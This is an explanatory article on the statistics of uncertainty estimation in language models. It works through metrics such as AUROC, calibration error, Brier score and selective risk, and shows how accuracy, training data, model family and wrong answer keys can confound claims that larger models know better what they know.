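# Accuracy, training data and model family as confounds in scaling studies of uncertainty estimation

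## What a scaling study of uncertainty measures

A language model can phrase a wrong answer as fluently as a right one, so people who rely on these models want a number for each answer that is higher when the answer is more likely to be correct. Researchers call this number a confidence score, and they call producing and testing such scores uncertainty quantification. A scaling study of uncertainty tests whether the scores get better as models get larger, measured by their number of parameters, the values adjusted during training.

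Many scaling studies report that larger models have better self-knowledge, meaning that their confidence tracks more closely which of their own answers are correct. But larger models also answer more questions correctly, have often been trained on more or better text, and in many comparisons come from a different developer than the smaller ones. Any of these differences can affect the measured relationship between size and self-knowledge.

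### From questions to a curve

In a scaling study of uncertainty, a researcher puts the same questions to models of several sizes, grades each answer as right or wrong, and assigns it a confidence score. A metric then combines the scores and grades into one number per model, which the researcher plots against parameter count.

The order of answers in a benchmark can distort results before any metric is applied. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen (2026) found that the correct option came first in all 817 items of a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. A model that tended to pick the first option would have scored well for that reason alone, so Shen shuffled the options before running any model.

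Grading can also introduce errors. String comparison works for trivia with one short answer, but for freer answers researchers often use another model as the judge, as Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) did in *Calibration Is Not Enough*. In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli (2026) corrected an automatic grader whose errors depended on answer length. After the correction, every model's accuracy rose by 2.7 to 13.3 points, and their accuracy ranking changed. Earlier versions of the paper had reported that more accurate models had less efficient confidence signals, but that result disappeared once the grader was corrected.

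Small models also tend to miss the requested format, so results at the small end of the curve can rest on fewer or less typical answers. Ten of Shen's eleven models gave a usable confidence more than 99% of the time, but the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 did so only 71.6% of the time. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 80 models, used a second model to turn the hedging words in each answer ("probably", "might") into an uncertainty score. Small models often left out such words or failed to follow the instructions. The second model tended to score those answers as very uncertain, and many of them were wrong, so the smallest models seemed good at telling their right answers from their wrong ones.

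The confidence score itself usually comes from one of four places:

- Answer probability: the model assigns a probability to each word piece it writes, and the average over the answer (Tao and colleagues take the geometric mean, so that long answers do not lose out) serves as confidence.
- Agreement among samples: the researcher asks the same question many times and checks how often the answers match. Semantic entropy, which *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes, first groups answers that mean the same thing and then measures the spread over the groups.
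- Stated confidence: the prompt asks for a number, say from 0 to 100, next to the answer.
- P(True): the model sees its own proposed answer and has to say whether it is true or false. The probability it puts on "True" is the confidence. Where that probability is out of reach, *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) also allows asking repeatedly and counting how often "True" comes back.

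### The metrics, on ten answers

Suppose a model has answered ten questions. The table lists its answers from most to least confident. In each row, the last two columns show what happens if a system gives only the answers down to that point and withholds the rest.

| Answer | Confidence | Correct? | Squared error | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | yes | 0.0025 | 10% | 0 |
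| 2 | 0.90 | yes | 0.0100 | 20% | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 | no | 0.7225 | 30% | 0.333 |
| 4 | 0.80 | yes | 0.0400 | 40% | 0.250 |
| 5 | 0.75 | yes | 0.0625 | 50% | 0.200 |
| 6 | 0.65 | yes | 0.1225 | 60% | 0.167 |
| 7 | 0.60 | no | 0.3600 | 70% | 0.286 |
| 8 | 0.55 | no | 0.3025 | 80% | 0.375 |
| 9 | 0.40 | yes | 0.3600 | 90% | 0.333 |
| 10 | 0.30 | no | 0.0900 | 100% | 0.400 |

Accuracy, written *a*, is the share of correct answers and does not depend on the confidence column. Six of the ten answers are correct, so *a* = 0.6.

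AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The six correct and four wrong answers in the table make 24 pairs. The correct answers at 0.95 and 0.90 rank above all four wrong ones, those at 0.80, 0.75 and 0.65 rank above three each, and the one at 0.40 ranks above one. The correct answer therefore ranks higher in 18 of the 24 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.75. A random order gives 0.5 on average and a perfect one gives 1. Halving every confidence in the table would not change AUROC, because it depends only on the order of the confidences and not on how accurate they are as probabilities.

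Confidence is calibrated when it matches accuracy, so 80% of the answers with 80% confidence should be correct. Calibration is usually summarized by the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, we sort the answers into bins of similar confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers. With two bins of five, the upper half of the table has average confidence 0.85 and accuracy 0.8, and the lower half has 0.50 and 0.4. The gaps are 0.05 and 0.10, so ECE is 0.075. With five bins of two, the same ten answers give 0.285. Binning changes ECE less in real studies, which have many more answers, but ECE values from different binning rules are still not comparable.

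The Brier score is the mean of the squared-error column, where the error is the difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 if correct, 0 if wrong). Lower is better. The score here is 0.207, while a constant confidence of 0.5 would score 0.25 on any set of questions. Xia and colleagues point out that ECE can be perfect even when the confidence carries no information about which answers are wrong, a weakness the Brier score doesn't share. If the model gave every answer in the table a confidence of 0.6, ECE would be 0, but the Brier score would worsen to 0.24 and AUROC would drop to 0.5.

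Selective prediction means answering only when confidence passes a threshold. Coverage is the share of questions answered, and selective risk is the error rate among those. With a threshold of 0.75, the model answers five of the ten questions and gets one wrong, so coverage is 50% and selective risk is 20%. A stricter threshold can increase the risk, which is 33% at 30% coverage. AURC, the area under the curve of selective risk against coverage, summarizes all thresholds in one number, and lower is better. For a finite sample, *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) interprets AURC as the mean of the selective risks at coverage 1/n, 2/n and so on up to 1. Here that is the mean of the last column, 0.234.

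Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) argue in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that AURC punishes confident mistakes too heavily. The model has answered only three questions by row 3, so the mistake there adds 1/3 to that row's risk, and it is counted again in every later row. Their alternative, AUGRC, divides the number of mistakes among the answered questions by the number of all questions, answered or not. Averaged over the same ten rows, it is 0.16.

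ECE and the Brier score can rank two models in the opposite order from AUROC. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn from the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, imagine two stock predictors. Model A is right 95% of the time and assigns a confidence of 0.95 to every prediction. Model B is right 40% of the time and assigns 0.6 when it is right and 0.4 when it is wrong. Model A does better on ECE (0 against 0.4) and on the Brier score (0.0475 against 0.16). But A's AUROC is 0.5, because its confidence never varies, while B's is 1, because its confidence is always higher when it is right. An investor who acted only on B's 0.6 predictions would never lose, yet a study that plots only ECE or the Brier score would rank B below A.

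The choice of confidence method matters about as much as the choice of metric. In tests of models that take images and text, *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that AUROC ranged from 0.59 to 0.74 across confidence methods but only from 0.67 to 0.75 across twelve models. A curve over model size therefore means little unless the same method is used for every model.

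### The 2022 study behind the claim

Much of this literature follows *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a study from the AI company Anthropic. The study tested language models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. The models shared a training set-up, and each had trained on 850 billion tokens, the word pieces developers use to measure training text.

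The calibration result comes from BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied tasks. The researchers showed the model each multiple-choice question with lettered options and took the probability of the chosen letter as its confidence. ECE, computed over ten bins with equal numbers of predictions, fell as the models grew. Calibration also depended a good deal on format. It was poorer when the model had to write out the option in full, which is BIG-Bench's default, and when "none of the above" replaced one of the options.

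For ranking, the main result concerns P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer. Unlike P(True), it is estimated from the question alone, without a proposed answer. The researchers added an extra output to each model, sampled 30 answers to every training question from the trivia set TriviaQA, and trained the model to predict how often its own samples were correct. They then tested it on three kinds of task absent from that training: arithmetic, writing Python functions, and Lambada, which asks for a missing word in a passage. AUROC generally rose with model size on all three, but it depended heavily on the task. The 52-billion-parameter model scored 0.928 on arithmetic, 0.687 on Python and 0.606 on Lambada.

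Some results did not improve with model size. On the programming test HumanEval, the AUROC for the spread of a model's sampled answers fell with size, because larger models wrote many different programs that all worked. The Brier score of P(True) did not improve with size on arithmetic, code or mathematical word problems. Small models got almost everything wrong on these tasks, so they could get an excellent score by giving every answer a confidence near zero.

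Kadavath and colleagues considered whether accuracy explained the calibration trend. They plotted ECE against accuracy for all the BIG-Bench tasks, found no noticeable correlation and saw no obvious causal link. But that plot compares tasks with one another. A scaling curve compares models on a fixed set of questions, and the plot doesn't show how ECE changes when a larger model gets more of them right.

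Later work mostly repeats the finding, but the effect is weaker in broader tests. Tao and colleagues found that both ECE and AUROC improved with size within Qwen3, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, though the gains levelled off and the 8-billion model was already competitive. Xia and colleagues tested eleven models with nine confidence methods. They found weaker improvements than earlier papers and suggested that those papers had often looked only at particular methods. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) infers that larger models are better calibrated from their higher accuracy and lower uncertainty. This doesn't follow, because a model that is 95% confident in everything and right 60% of the time also shows low uncertainty.

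### Rival explanations of the same curve

The number of training tokens, the data mix (the proportions and quality of the sources in the training text) and the model family are confounders because they vary with model size and also affect the metric. Igelström, Craig and colleagues (2022), in *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, trace confounding to an uncontrolled common cause of the exposure and the outcome. In a scaling study, the exposure is the parameter count and the outcome is the metric. A developer's budget is one such cause, since a larger budget pays for more parameters and also for more and better text. The effect of the text then appears in the scaling curve as an effect of size.

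*SELFDOUBT* (2026) has a plot of this type. AUROC for its own method rises from 0.7745 for Qwen3-4B, at the small end, to 0.8406 for GPT OSS 120B, at the large end, but the two models come from different developers and have different training recipes. Kadavath and colleagues avoided this problem by using one model family, with every model trained on the same number of tokens. Tao and colleagues partly avoided it by using the Qwen3 series.

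Accuracy is, strictly speaking, a mediator rather than a confound. Adding parameters raises accuracy, which in turn changes the metric.

All eleven of Shen's models had a median stated confidence between 0.80 and 1.00 on both question sets, whatever their size. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma 3's accuracy rose from 25.5% at 1 billion parameters to 89.2% at 12 billion, and its ECE fell from 0.687 to 0.068. ECE fell because accuracy rose closer to the model's stated confidence, which was already high at the smaller size. AUROC stayed near chance, at 0.516 for the small model and 0.509 for the large one. In the Qwen2.5 family, however, AUROC rose from 0.522 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.655 at 14 billion.

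Whether to adjust for accuracy depends on the question. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, gives an analogous example in which a drug causes headaches, patients take aspirin for them, and the aspirin has its own effect on the disease. Researchers need the drug's total effect, including its effect through aspirin, to decide whether it helps the population as it actually behaves. If they want to decide whether patients on the drug should take aspirin at all, they need the drug's effect at a fixed level of aspirin, which Pearl calls the controlled direct effect.

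Accuracy is a mediator, meaning that part of the effect of model size passes through it. A company choosing between a small and a large model for a help desk that passes doubtful questions to a person wants the total effect of size. It cares how many wrong answers reach customers, whether the large model reduces them by answering more questions correctly or by flagging its errors more reliably. Someone who asks whether large models are better at judging their own answers wants the effect that remains at equal accuracy. Adjusting for training tokens, data mix and model family helps answer both questions. Adjusting for accuracy helps only with the second, and it distorts the answer to the first because it removes part of the effect of size. *Statistical causal inference methods for observational research in PER* (2023), a primer for physics education researchers, gives a numerical example in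 which the direct effect is 0.35 and the indirect effect is 0.2 × 0.65 = 0.13. The total effect is 0.48, but controlling for the mediator recovers only 0.35.

That subtraction is valid only under two conditions, which scaling studies may well violate. The first is that the direct effect is the same at every level of the mediator. Size could improve confidence a lot among models that get half the questions right and hardly at all among models that get nine in ten right, so an effect "at equal accuracy" should be reported with the accuracy at which it holds. The second is that nothing else affects both accuracy and the metric, but the training text plausibly does. Suppose a researcher pairs a 7-billion and a 70-billion model because they score the same on a test. The small model must have made up for its size, perhaps with better text, in which case the matching has introduced a difference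 in training data. Igelström and colleagues call a variable with two causes, as accuracy has here in size and training text, a collider, and holding it fixed can create an association that was not there before.

The two effects can even have opposite signs. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) found that the larger model within a generation consistently had the lower (better) Brier score. For example, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. The models in that comparison could differ in accuracy. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) held accuracy fixed across three models of 8 to 14 billion parameters by keeping only the questions from the hard exam set MMLU-Pro that all three answered correctly (780) or all three answered incorrectly (656), which gave each model an accuracy of 0.543. On those questions, the Brier score got worse as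 model size increased. This is weak evidence because it comes from only three models in a narrow size range. Another limitation, according to the paper, is that the filter probably keeps extremely easy and extremely hard questions.

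## Why AUROC changes when accuracy changes

Researchers who compare models of different accuracy often choose AUROC because they expect accuracy not to affect it. Galil and colleagues gave this reason in their study of 523 image classifiers, writing that AUROC can "normalize" the accuracy differences that distort other metrics. This expectation is correct under one condition, which rarely holds when a model gets larger.

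### When accuracy has no effect

AUROC compares one correct answer with one wrong answer at a time, so it doesn't depend on how many there are of each. The ten answers that illustrated the metrics earlier, six correct and four wrong, have an AUROC of 0.75. If we copy every correct answer along with its confidence, there are twelve correct answers and four wrong ones, and accuracy rises from 60% to 75%. The number of pairs doubles from 24 to 48, the number in the right order doubles from 18 to 36, and AUROC stays at 0.75.

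In general, AUROC depends only on two distributions: the confidences of the correct answers and the confidences of the wrong ones. As long as both stay fixed, accuracy can take any value between 0 and 100% without changing AUROC. (At exactly 0 or 100% there are no pairs to compare, and AUROC is undefined.)

*Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) tested seven language models on English exam questions and on professional translations of the same questions into 16 African languages. Average AUROC was 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages, where accuracy was about half as high. To test whether the smaller share of correct answers caused the gap, Grimbly discarded correct English answers at random until the accuracies matched, but the gap stayed at about 0.22.

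Discarding answers at random preserves the distributions of uncertainty scores for correct and wrong answers, but the wrong answers a model corrects as it improves are not a random sample of its wrong answers.

### Which errors disappear

In the ten-answer example, the wrong answers have confidences of 0.85, 0.60, 0.55 and 0.30. Suppose a larger model corrects one of them, raising accuracy to 70%, and all ten confidences stay the same. If it corrects the answer at 0.85, AUROC rises from 0.75 to 0.90. If it corrects the one at 0.30, AUROC falls to 0.57.

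Confidence more plausibly rises when an answer becomes correct. Suppose the answer at 0.30 becomes correct and its confidence rises to 0.97. The model now gets one more answer right, and its confidence has moved in the right direction, but AUROC still falls from 0.75 to 0.71. This is because the wrong answer that was easiest to detect is gone, and the three that remain have confidences similar to those of many correct answers.

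AUROC can change with accuracy because the mix of questions a model gets wrong changes. A small model's errors may include many guesses made with low confidence, which are easy to tell from correct answers. If a larger model gets those questions right, more of its remaining errors are near misses, which are harder to tell from correct answers.

In *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation*, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2019) report that larger image classifiers made fewer errors, but that a larger share of those errors were high-confidence answers. Their evidence is a fall in AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well low confidence picks out errors. But AUPR tends to fall whenever errors become rarer, so this is weaker evidence than it seems. For example, a random ordering has an AUPR about equal to the error rate.

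Grimbly shows the effect of question difficulty more directly. It rated each English question by how often up to 5,226 other language models got it wrong, then kept only the hardest tenth. AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.54, close to chance, although the models and the confidence method were the same. When the ratings were instead based on the other models in the study, accuracy on the hardest tenth was 16% and AUROC was 0.37, so wrong answers tended to have higher confidence than correct ones.

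Grimbly found that AUROC rose with accuracy across whole question sets. In the Qwen2.5 family, English accuracy went from 55% at 1.5 billion parameters to 82% at 32 billion, and AUROC rose by about 0.07 for each ten-point gain in accuracy. In a scaling study, this would appear as an improvement with size. But results from different languages, even for a single model, lie close to the same line relating AUROC to accuracy. With the parameter count fixed at 32 billion, Qwen2.5 had an AUROC of 0.895 in English, where its accuracy was 82%, and 0.631 in the African languages, where its accuracy was 39%.

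Because of the shared line, a rise in AUROC with size is not, on its own, evidence of better self-knowledge at a given accuracy. The line doesn't prove that accuracy explains all of the change in AUROC, however. A model that reads a language poorly may be worse both at answering the questions and at judging its answers, and Grimbly warns against concluding that confidence works equally well in both settings.

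Psychologists encountered the same problem when they measured how well people's confidence tracks their performance. Katyal and Fleming (2024) write in *The future of metacognition research* that AUROC is sensitive to how well the person does the task. Researchers therefore have to match performance between the people or conditions they compare, or apply corrections based on signal detection theory. Katyal and Fleming add that when an experiment varies the difficulty of the task, people can use difficulty as a cue, which makes them seem to have more insight into their own performance than they do. Language models could do the same on a benchmark that mixes easy and hard questions. A model that only recognized which questions were easy would have a good AUROC.

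### AUROC for a perfectly calibrated model

AUROC can vary widely even when a model is perfectly calibrated, meaning that an answer with confidence *p* is correct with probability *p*. The accuracy *a* of such a model is the average of *p* over all questions.

Draw two questions at random, with confidences *p*₁ and *p*₂, and call the higher one *h* and the lower one *l*. There are two ways for exactly one of the answers to be correct:

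- The more confident answer is correct and the other is wrong. This has probability *h*(1 − *l*), and the pair is in the right order.
- The less confident answer is correct and the other is wrong. This has probability *l*(1 − *h*), and the pair is in the wrong order.

The difference between these probabilities is *h* − *l*, which equals |*p*₁ − *p*₂|. Averaged over all pairs of questions, their sum is 2*a*(1 − *a*), the probability that one of two random answers is correct and the other is wrong. AUROC is the share of such pairs in the right order, and that share exceeds one half by half the difference divided by the sum:

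AUROC = 1/2 + E|*p*₁ − *p*₂| / (4*a*(1 − *a*))

Here E|*p*₁ − *p*₂| is the average gap in confidence between two random questions. Pairs with equal confidence add zero to this average, which matches the rule that ties count half. The formula also follows from a more general result in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016), which gives the distance between any score's AUROC and the best possible AUROC. For a constant score, whose AUROC is 0.5, that distance is the second term above.

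Accuracy appears in the denominator, but it is also tied to the numerator, because the average confidence can only be near 0 or 1 if most of the confidences are. Consider three calibrated models:

| Model | Confidences | Accuracy | Average gap | 4*a*(1 − *a*) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 90% of questions at 0.1, 10% at 0.2 | 11% | 0.018 | 0.392 | 0.55 |
| Medium | 50% at 0.9, 50% at 0.1 | 50% | 0.400 | 1.000 | 0.90 |
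| Large | 80% at 0.9, 20% at 0.5 | 82% | 0.128 | 0.590 | 0.72 |

For the small model, two randomly chosen questions have different confidences with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. When the confidences differ, they differ by 0.1, so the average gap is 0.18 × 0.1 = 0.018. The same calculation gives the gaps in the other rows.

Self-knowledge would appear to improve with size in a study of only the small and medium models, and to worsen with size in a study of only the medium and large ones. Yet all three models are perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.

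The differences in AUROC are still real. The small model's confidence barely distinguishes its correct answers from its errors, so it would be almost no help to a user who wanted to filter out the errors. But that could be because nearly all the questions are too hard for the model. On an easier set, the same model might be 90% confident on half the questions and 10% confident on the rest, and its AUROC would be 0.90 too.

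Accuracy doesn't determine AUROC by itself either. *Risk prediction for individual patients*, a medical statistics paper, simulated perfectly calibrated risk scores with different distributions. AUROC was 0.67 when the risks followed a normal distribution, 0.83 when they were uniform, and 0.93 when most were close to 0 or 1. The formula also gives 0.83 for the uniform case, where the average gap is 1/3 and *a* is 1/2, so AUROC is 1/2 + 1/3. The paper also tested two distributions that slope steadily, one downward and one upward. AUROC was 0.80 for both, although the average risk, which corresponds to accuracy here, is one third for the downward slope and two thirds for the upward one.

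A model can even become much more accurate with little change in AUROC, if it improves by a similar amount on every question. Suppose a calibrated model has confidence 0.25 on half the questions and 0.75 on the other half, so its accuracy is 50% and its AUROC is 0.75. If the odds of a correct answer triple on every question, the confidences become 0.5 and 0.9, accuracy rises to 70%, and AUROC falls only to 0.74. Tripling the odds again raises accuracy to 86% and lowers AUROC to 0.72. AUROC changes much more in the table of three models because the improvement there is uneven. Between the small and medium models, for example, the chance of a correct answer goes from near zero to near one on half the questions, while the rest stay hard.

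No single correction converts an AUROC at one accuracy to its value at another, because the size and direction of the change depend on which questions the larger model gets right that the smaller one didn't.

### The DenseNet experiment and the reply to it

Ding and colleagues argued that comparing the AUROC of different models can be misleading. They trained a DenseNet, a type of image classifier, on the CIFAR-10 image dataset and recorded its confidence on 10,000 test images. They then created less accurate versions of it by changing the correct answers with the lowest confidence to wrong answers, leaving every confidence as it was.

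| Correct answers turned into errors | Accuracy | AUROC (× 100) | AURC (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.3% | 93.71 | 0.438 |
| 20 | 95.1% | 94.17 | 0.439 |
| 100 | 94.3% | 95.80 | 0.456 |
| 300 | 92.3% | 98.08 | 0.605 |

AUROC improves here even though the model becomes less accurate, because each of the 300 new errors has lower confidence than all 9,230 remaining correct answers and so adds only correctly ordered pairs. Changing those 300 answers from correct to wrong also removes every pair in which one of them was correct but had lower confidence than an error.

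The altered versions have no advantage for selective prediction. At any confidence threshold, the original model gives the same answers or better ones, and AURC ranks the models accordingly. Ding and colleagues therefore recommended AURC for comparing different models, although AURC depends heavily on accuracy.

In a scaling study, these rows would appear in reverse order, with the less accurate model first. If a larger model corrected exactly those 300 answers, accuracy would rise from 92.3% to 95.3%, but AUROC would fall by more than four points, and the study might report that self-knowledge had declined.

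Galil and colleagues replied that the construction is artificial. A classifier computes its confidence from the same internal scores as its answer, so when the answer changes, the confidence normally changes too. The scores would have to shift in a very precise way for 300 answers to become wrong while every confidence stayed the same.

Galil and colleagues also dispute that the altered model is worse at estimating its uncertainty. If one kept turning low-confidence answers into errors, AUROC would eventually reach 1, meaning that every correct answer would rank above every wrong one. A user could then pick a confidence threshold that accepts every correct answer and no errors. They consider this a real improvement that AUROC should reflect.

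That is true of how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones, but the user gains nothing from it. Above that threshold, both models give the same answers, all of them correct. They differ only below it, where the original model gets some answers right and the altered version gets none. The altered version's confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones perfectly because it misses every hard case.

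Their strongest reply is that the rank correlation between AUROC and accuracy was only 0.03 across the 523 classifiers, and the classifier with the highest AUROC had the fourth-highest accuracy. If making more mistakes generally raised a model's AUROC, the correlation should have been clearly negative.

The DenseNet experiment shows that AUROC can rise purely because accuracy falls, and that changing 20 answers in 10,000 is enough to move it by half a point, though it doesn't show that this happens often. The reply found a correlation near zero between accuracy and AUROC across a large and varied collection of classifiers, so less accurate models did not tend to have higher AUROC. This doesn't rule out an effect of accuracy, because the correlation within individual architecture families was often strongly positive or strongly negative, and these can cancel out when the families are pooled.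 In Grimbly's study of language models, accuracy and AUROC had a correlation of 0.92 across the African-language results, so the near-zero figure doesn't carry over to language models.

When two models have the same accuracy, comparing them by AUROC and by selective risk is less likely to give different answers. Ding and colleagues proved that, in this case, one model's ROC curve (the curve whose area is AUROC) is at least as good as the other's everywhere if and only if its curve of selective risk against coverage is too.

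### Wrong answer keys

All of this assumes that the grades are correct. Some benchmark answer keys are wrong, and these errors lower the measured AUROC much more for accurate models than for inaccurate ones.

Suppose a share *e* of the questions has a wrong key, unrelated to the model's confidence, and that the only effect is to mark some correct answers as wrong. (A wrong answer could also happen to match a wrong key, but this is rarer.) The answers marked wrong then consist of two groups: the real errors, which make up 1 − *a* of all answers, and the mismarked correct answers, which make up *ae*. The share of mismarked answers among those marked wrong is

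*s* = *ae* / (1 − *a* + *ae*)

When we compare an answer marked correct with a real error, the correct one has higher confidence with probability equal to the true AUROC. When we compare it with a mismarked answer, both are in fact correct, so the probability is one half. Therefore:

measured AUROC = (1 − *s*) × true AUROC + *s*/2

If 3% of the answer keys are wrong and the model's accuracy is 60%, *s* is 0.018/0.418, or about 4%, and a true AUROC of 0.85 is measured as 0.835. If accuracy is 95%, *s* is 0.0285/0.0785, or about 36%, and the same true AUROC is measured as 0.723. The number of wrong keys is the same, but the more accurate model makes so few real errors that correct answers mismarked as wrong are more than a third of all the answers marked wrong.

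The table gives the measured AUROC for a true value of 0.85:

| True accuracy | 1% wrong keys | 3% wrong keys | 5% wrong keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.845 | 0.835 | 0.826 |
| 80% | 0.837 | 0.813 | 0.792 |
| 90% | 0.821 | 0.776 | 0.741 |
| 95% | 0.794 | 0.723 | 0.679 |
| 99% | 0.676 | 0.588 | 0.559 |

A model family with constant self-knowledge would therefore seem to get worse as it grew. Wrong answer keys can also hide a real improvement. If 3% of the keys are wrong, a model with 95% accuracy whose confidence perfectly separates its correct answers from its errors would have a measured AUROC of only 0.82. That is lower than the measured AUROC of 0.835 for the model with 60% accuracy and a true AUROC of 0.85.

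Recent audits suggest that 3% is a realistic figure for some benchmarks and far too low for others:

- *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found two wrong keys among 73 multiple-choice statistics questions, or 2.7%. Both were in the same high-school exam.
- Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, checked samples from 15 popular benchmarks. Of 300 questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, 26 were contradictory, ambiguous or otherwise flawed, and one more had a wrong answer. On most of the 15 benchmarks, such problems accounted for more than half of the errors that models seemed to make.
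- *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) found annotation errors in 42.5% and 42% of two datasets that pair English sentences with translations into formal logic. Correcting them changed estimates of model performance by up to 23 points.
- Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, reviewed the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test across many subjects. They confirmed 668 questions as they stood, revised 1,143, and could not settle the other 689. Some revisions concerned only the explanation of the answer, which doesn't affect grading.

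These figures variously count ambiguous questions, wrong answer keys and flawed translations into logic, but the result from Vendrow and colleagues applies directly to the formula. If half of the answers marked wrong are actually correct, *s* is 0.5, and a true AUROC of 0.85 is measured as 0.675.

The least realistic assumption is that wrong keys are unrelated to confidence. Zhai and colleagues found that the kind and frequency of flaws varied by subject, and that models' confidence was strongly associated with errors in the questions and keys. In the example with 95% accuracy and 3% wrong keys, the measured AUROC would be about 0.54 if the mismarked answers were the model's most confident correct ones, and about 0.9 if they were its least confident. Wrong keys on easy questions therefore distort the measured AUROC more than wrong keys on hard ones.

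Grimbly's study offers a small check of the formula on real data. MMLU-Redux, an audit of the benchmark that supplied the study's questions, covered 298 of them and flagged 17. If all 17 had wrong answer keys, the formula predicts that removing them would change the gap between English and the African languages by about 0.02. The gap stayed at 0.22 after they were removed. Either many of the flagged questions had usable keys, or the models had low confidence on them.

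Automatic graders add errors of their own, and these go in both directions. *Knowing Before Saying* (2025) compared the grades of GPT-4o mini with those of human annotators on three sets of math problems and found agreement of 90.9%, 94.8% and 93.4%. To include errors in both directions, let *r* be the share of answers marked correct that really are correct, and *s*, as before, the share of answers marked wrong that really are correct. Then:

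measured AUROC = 1/2 + (*r* − *s*) × (true AUROC − 1/2)

*Learning Only from Relevant Keywords and Unlabeled Documents* (2019) states the relationship in this form, using a setting from *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019). If a grader reverses 5% of all grades at random, a true AUROC of 0.85 is measured as 0.81 when accuracy is 60% and as 0.67 when accuracy is 95%. Real graders do not make errors at random; the errors of the grader that Cacioli corrected depended on answer length.

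Checking the grades takes less work than modeling the noise because the harmful grading errors are concentrated in a small number of answers. On 1,000 questions with 3% wrong keys, a model with 95% accuracy has about 79 answers marked wrong, about 29 of which are actually correct, and a person can review all 79. Vendrow and colleagues inspected every question that at least one of several strong models got wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* reviewed only those that at most one model got right, a narrower filter that can miss a wrong key if two models happen to match it. Neither method finds a wrong key that all the models match. With either method, researchers need to regrade every model in the study with the corrected key, because correcting only the largest model's grades would introduce a new difference between the sizes.

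## Why calibration error and selective-prediction scores change when accuracy changes

Suppose a model reports 90% confidence on every answer. If it gets half the questions right, its ECE is 0.40. If a larger model also reports 90% on every answer but gets 85% right, its ECE is 0.05. A scaling study would show an eightfold improvement in calibration, although neither model's confidence distinguishes correct answers from incorrect ones. A third model that reports the same 90% but has 98% accuracy would have an ECE of 0.08, so calibration would seem to get worse.

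AUROC is 0.5 for all three models. It changes with accuracy only when the mix of wrong answers changes, whereas ECE, the Brier score and selective-prediction scores depend directly on accuracy.

### Calibration error and average confidence

ECE can never be smaller than the gap between a model's average confidence and its accuracy, because ECE averages the sizes of the gaps in the bins and ignores their direction, while overconfident and underconfident bins partly cancel in the overall gap. If every bin errs in the same direction, the two numbers are equal. In the ten-answer example from the first section, average confidence is 0.675 and accuracy is 0.6, a gap of 0.075. With two bins, both are overconfident, so the ECE is also 0.075.

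Galil and colleagues wrote that binning keeps overall accuracy from affecting ECE. This is true if a model becomes more accurate by moving answers from low-confidence to high-confidence bins while the confidence in each bin still matches its accuracy. But if accuracy rises within the bins and confidence stays the same, ECE changes by as much as accuracy does. The effect of accuracy on ECE therefore depends on how much confidence changes when accuracy changes.

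### The hard-easy effect

People's confidence changes too little as tests get harder, so they are overconfident on hard tests and less overconfident, or even underconfident, on easy ones. Psychologists have known about this since the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in eleven language models. Across all the question sets, the models reported 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic questions from a law school admission test, where average accuracy was 58.6%, and underconfident on easier science and reading questions. The smallest model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, was the exception.

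Logic and reading questions differ in more than difficulty, so the researchers built LifeEval, a test in which only difficulty changes. Each prompt gives a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model outputs an estimated age at death and the probability that this estimate is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the actual age. US life tables supply the actual probability. The models' average confidence was 34.2% for the 1-year range, where the actual probability was 9.6%, and 80.5% for the 20-year range, where the actual probability was 92.0%.

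Between the hardest and the easiest version, the actual probability rose by 82 points and confidence by only 46, or 0.56 points of confidence per point of accuracy. If we draw a straight line between the two results, confidence matches accuracy at about 66%, and

average confidence − accuracy ≈ 0.44 × (66% − accuracy)

If the same line described models of different sizes on one set of questions, a rise in accuracy from 40% to 60% would shrink the gap from 11 points to about 3. A rise from 70% to 90% would widen it from 2 points to 11, with the larger models underconfident. Calibration would therefore appear to improve with size on a hard benchmark and get worse on an easy one.

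LifeEval varies task difficulty, not model size, so applying the line to a scaling curve is an extrapolation. But the explanation Michael and colleagues favor would apply to both. If confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, it only partly reflects anything that makes a question easier or harder for the model, including differences in model size.

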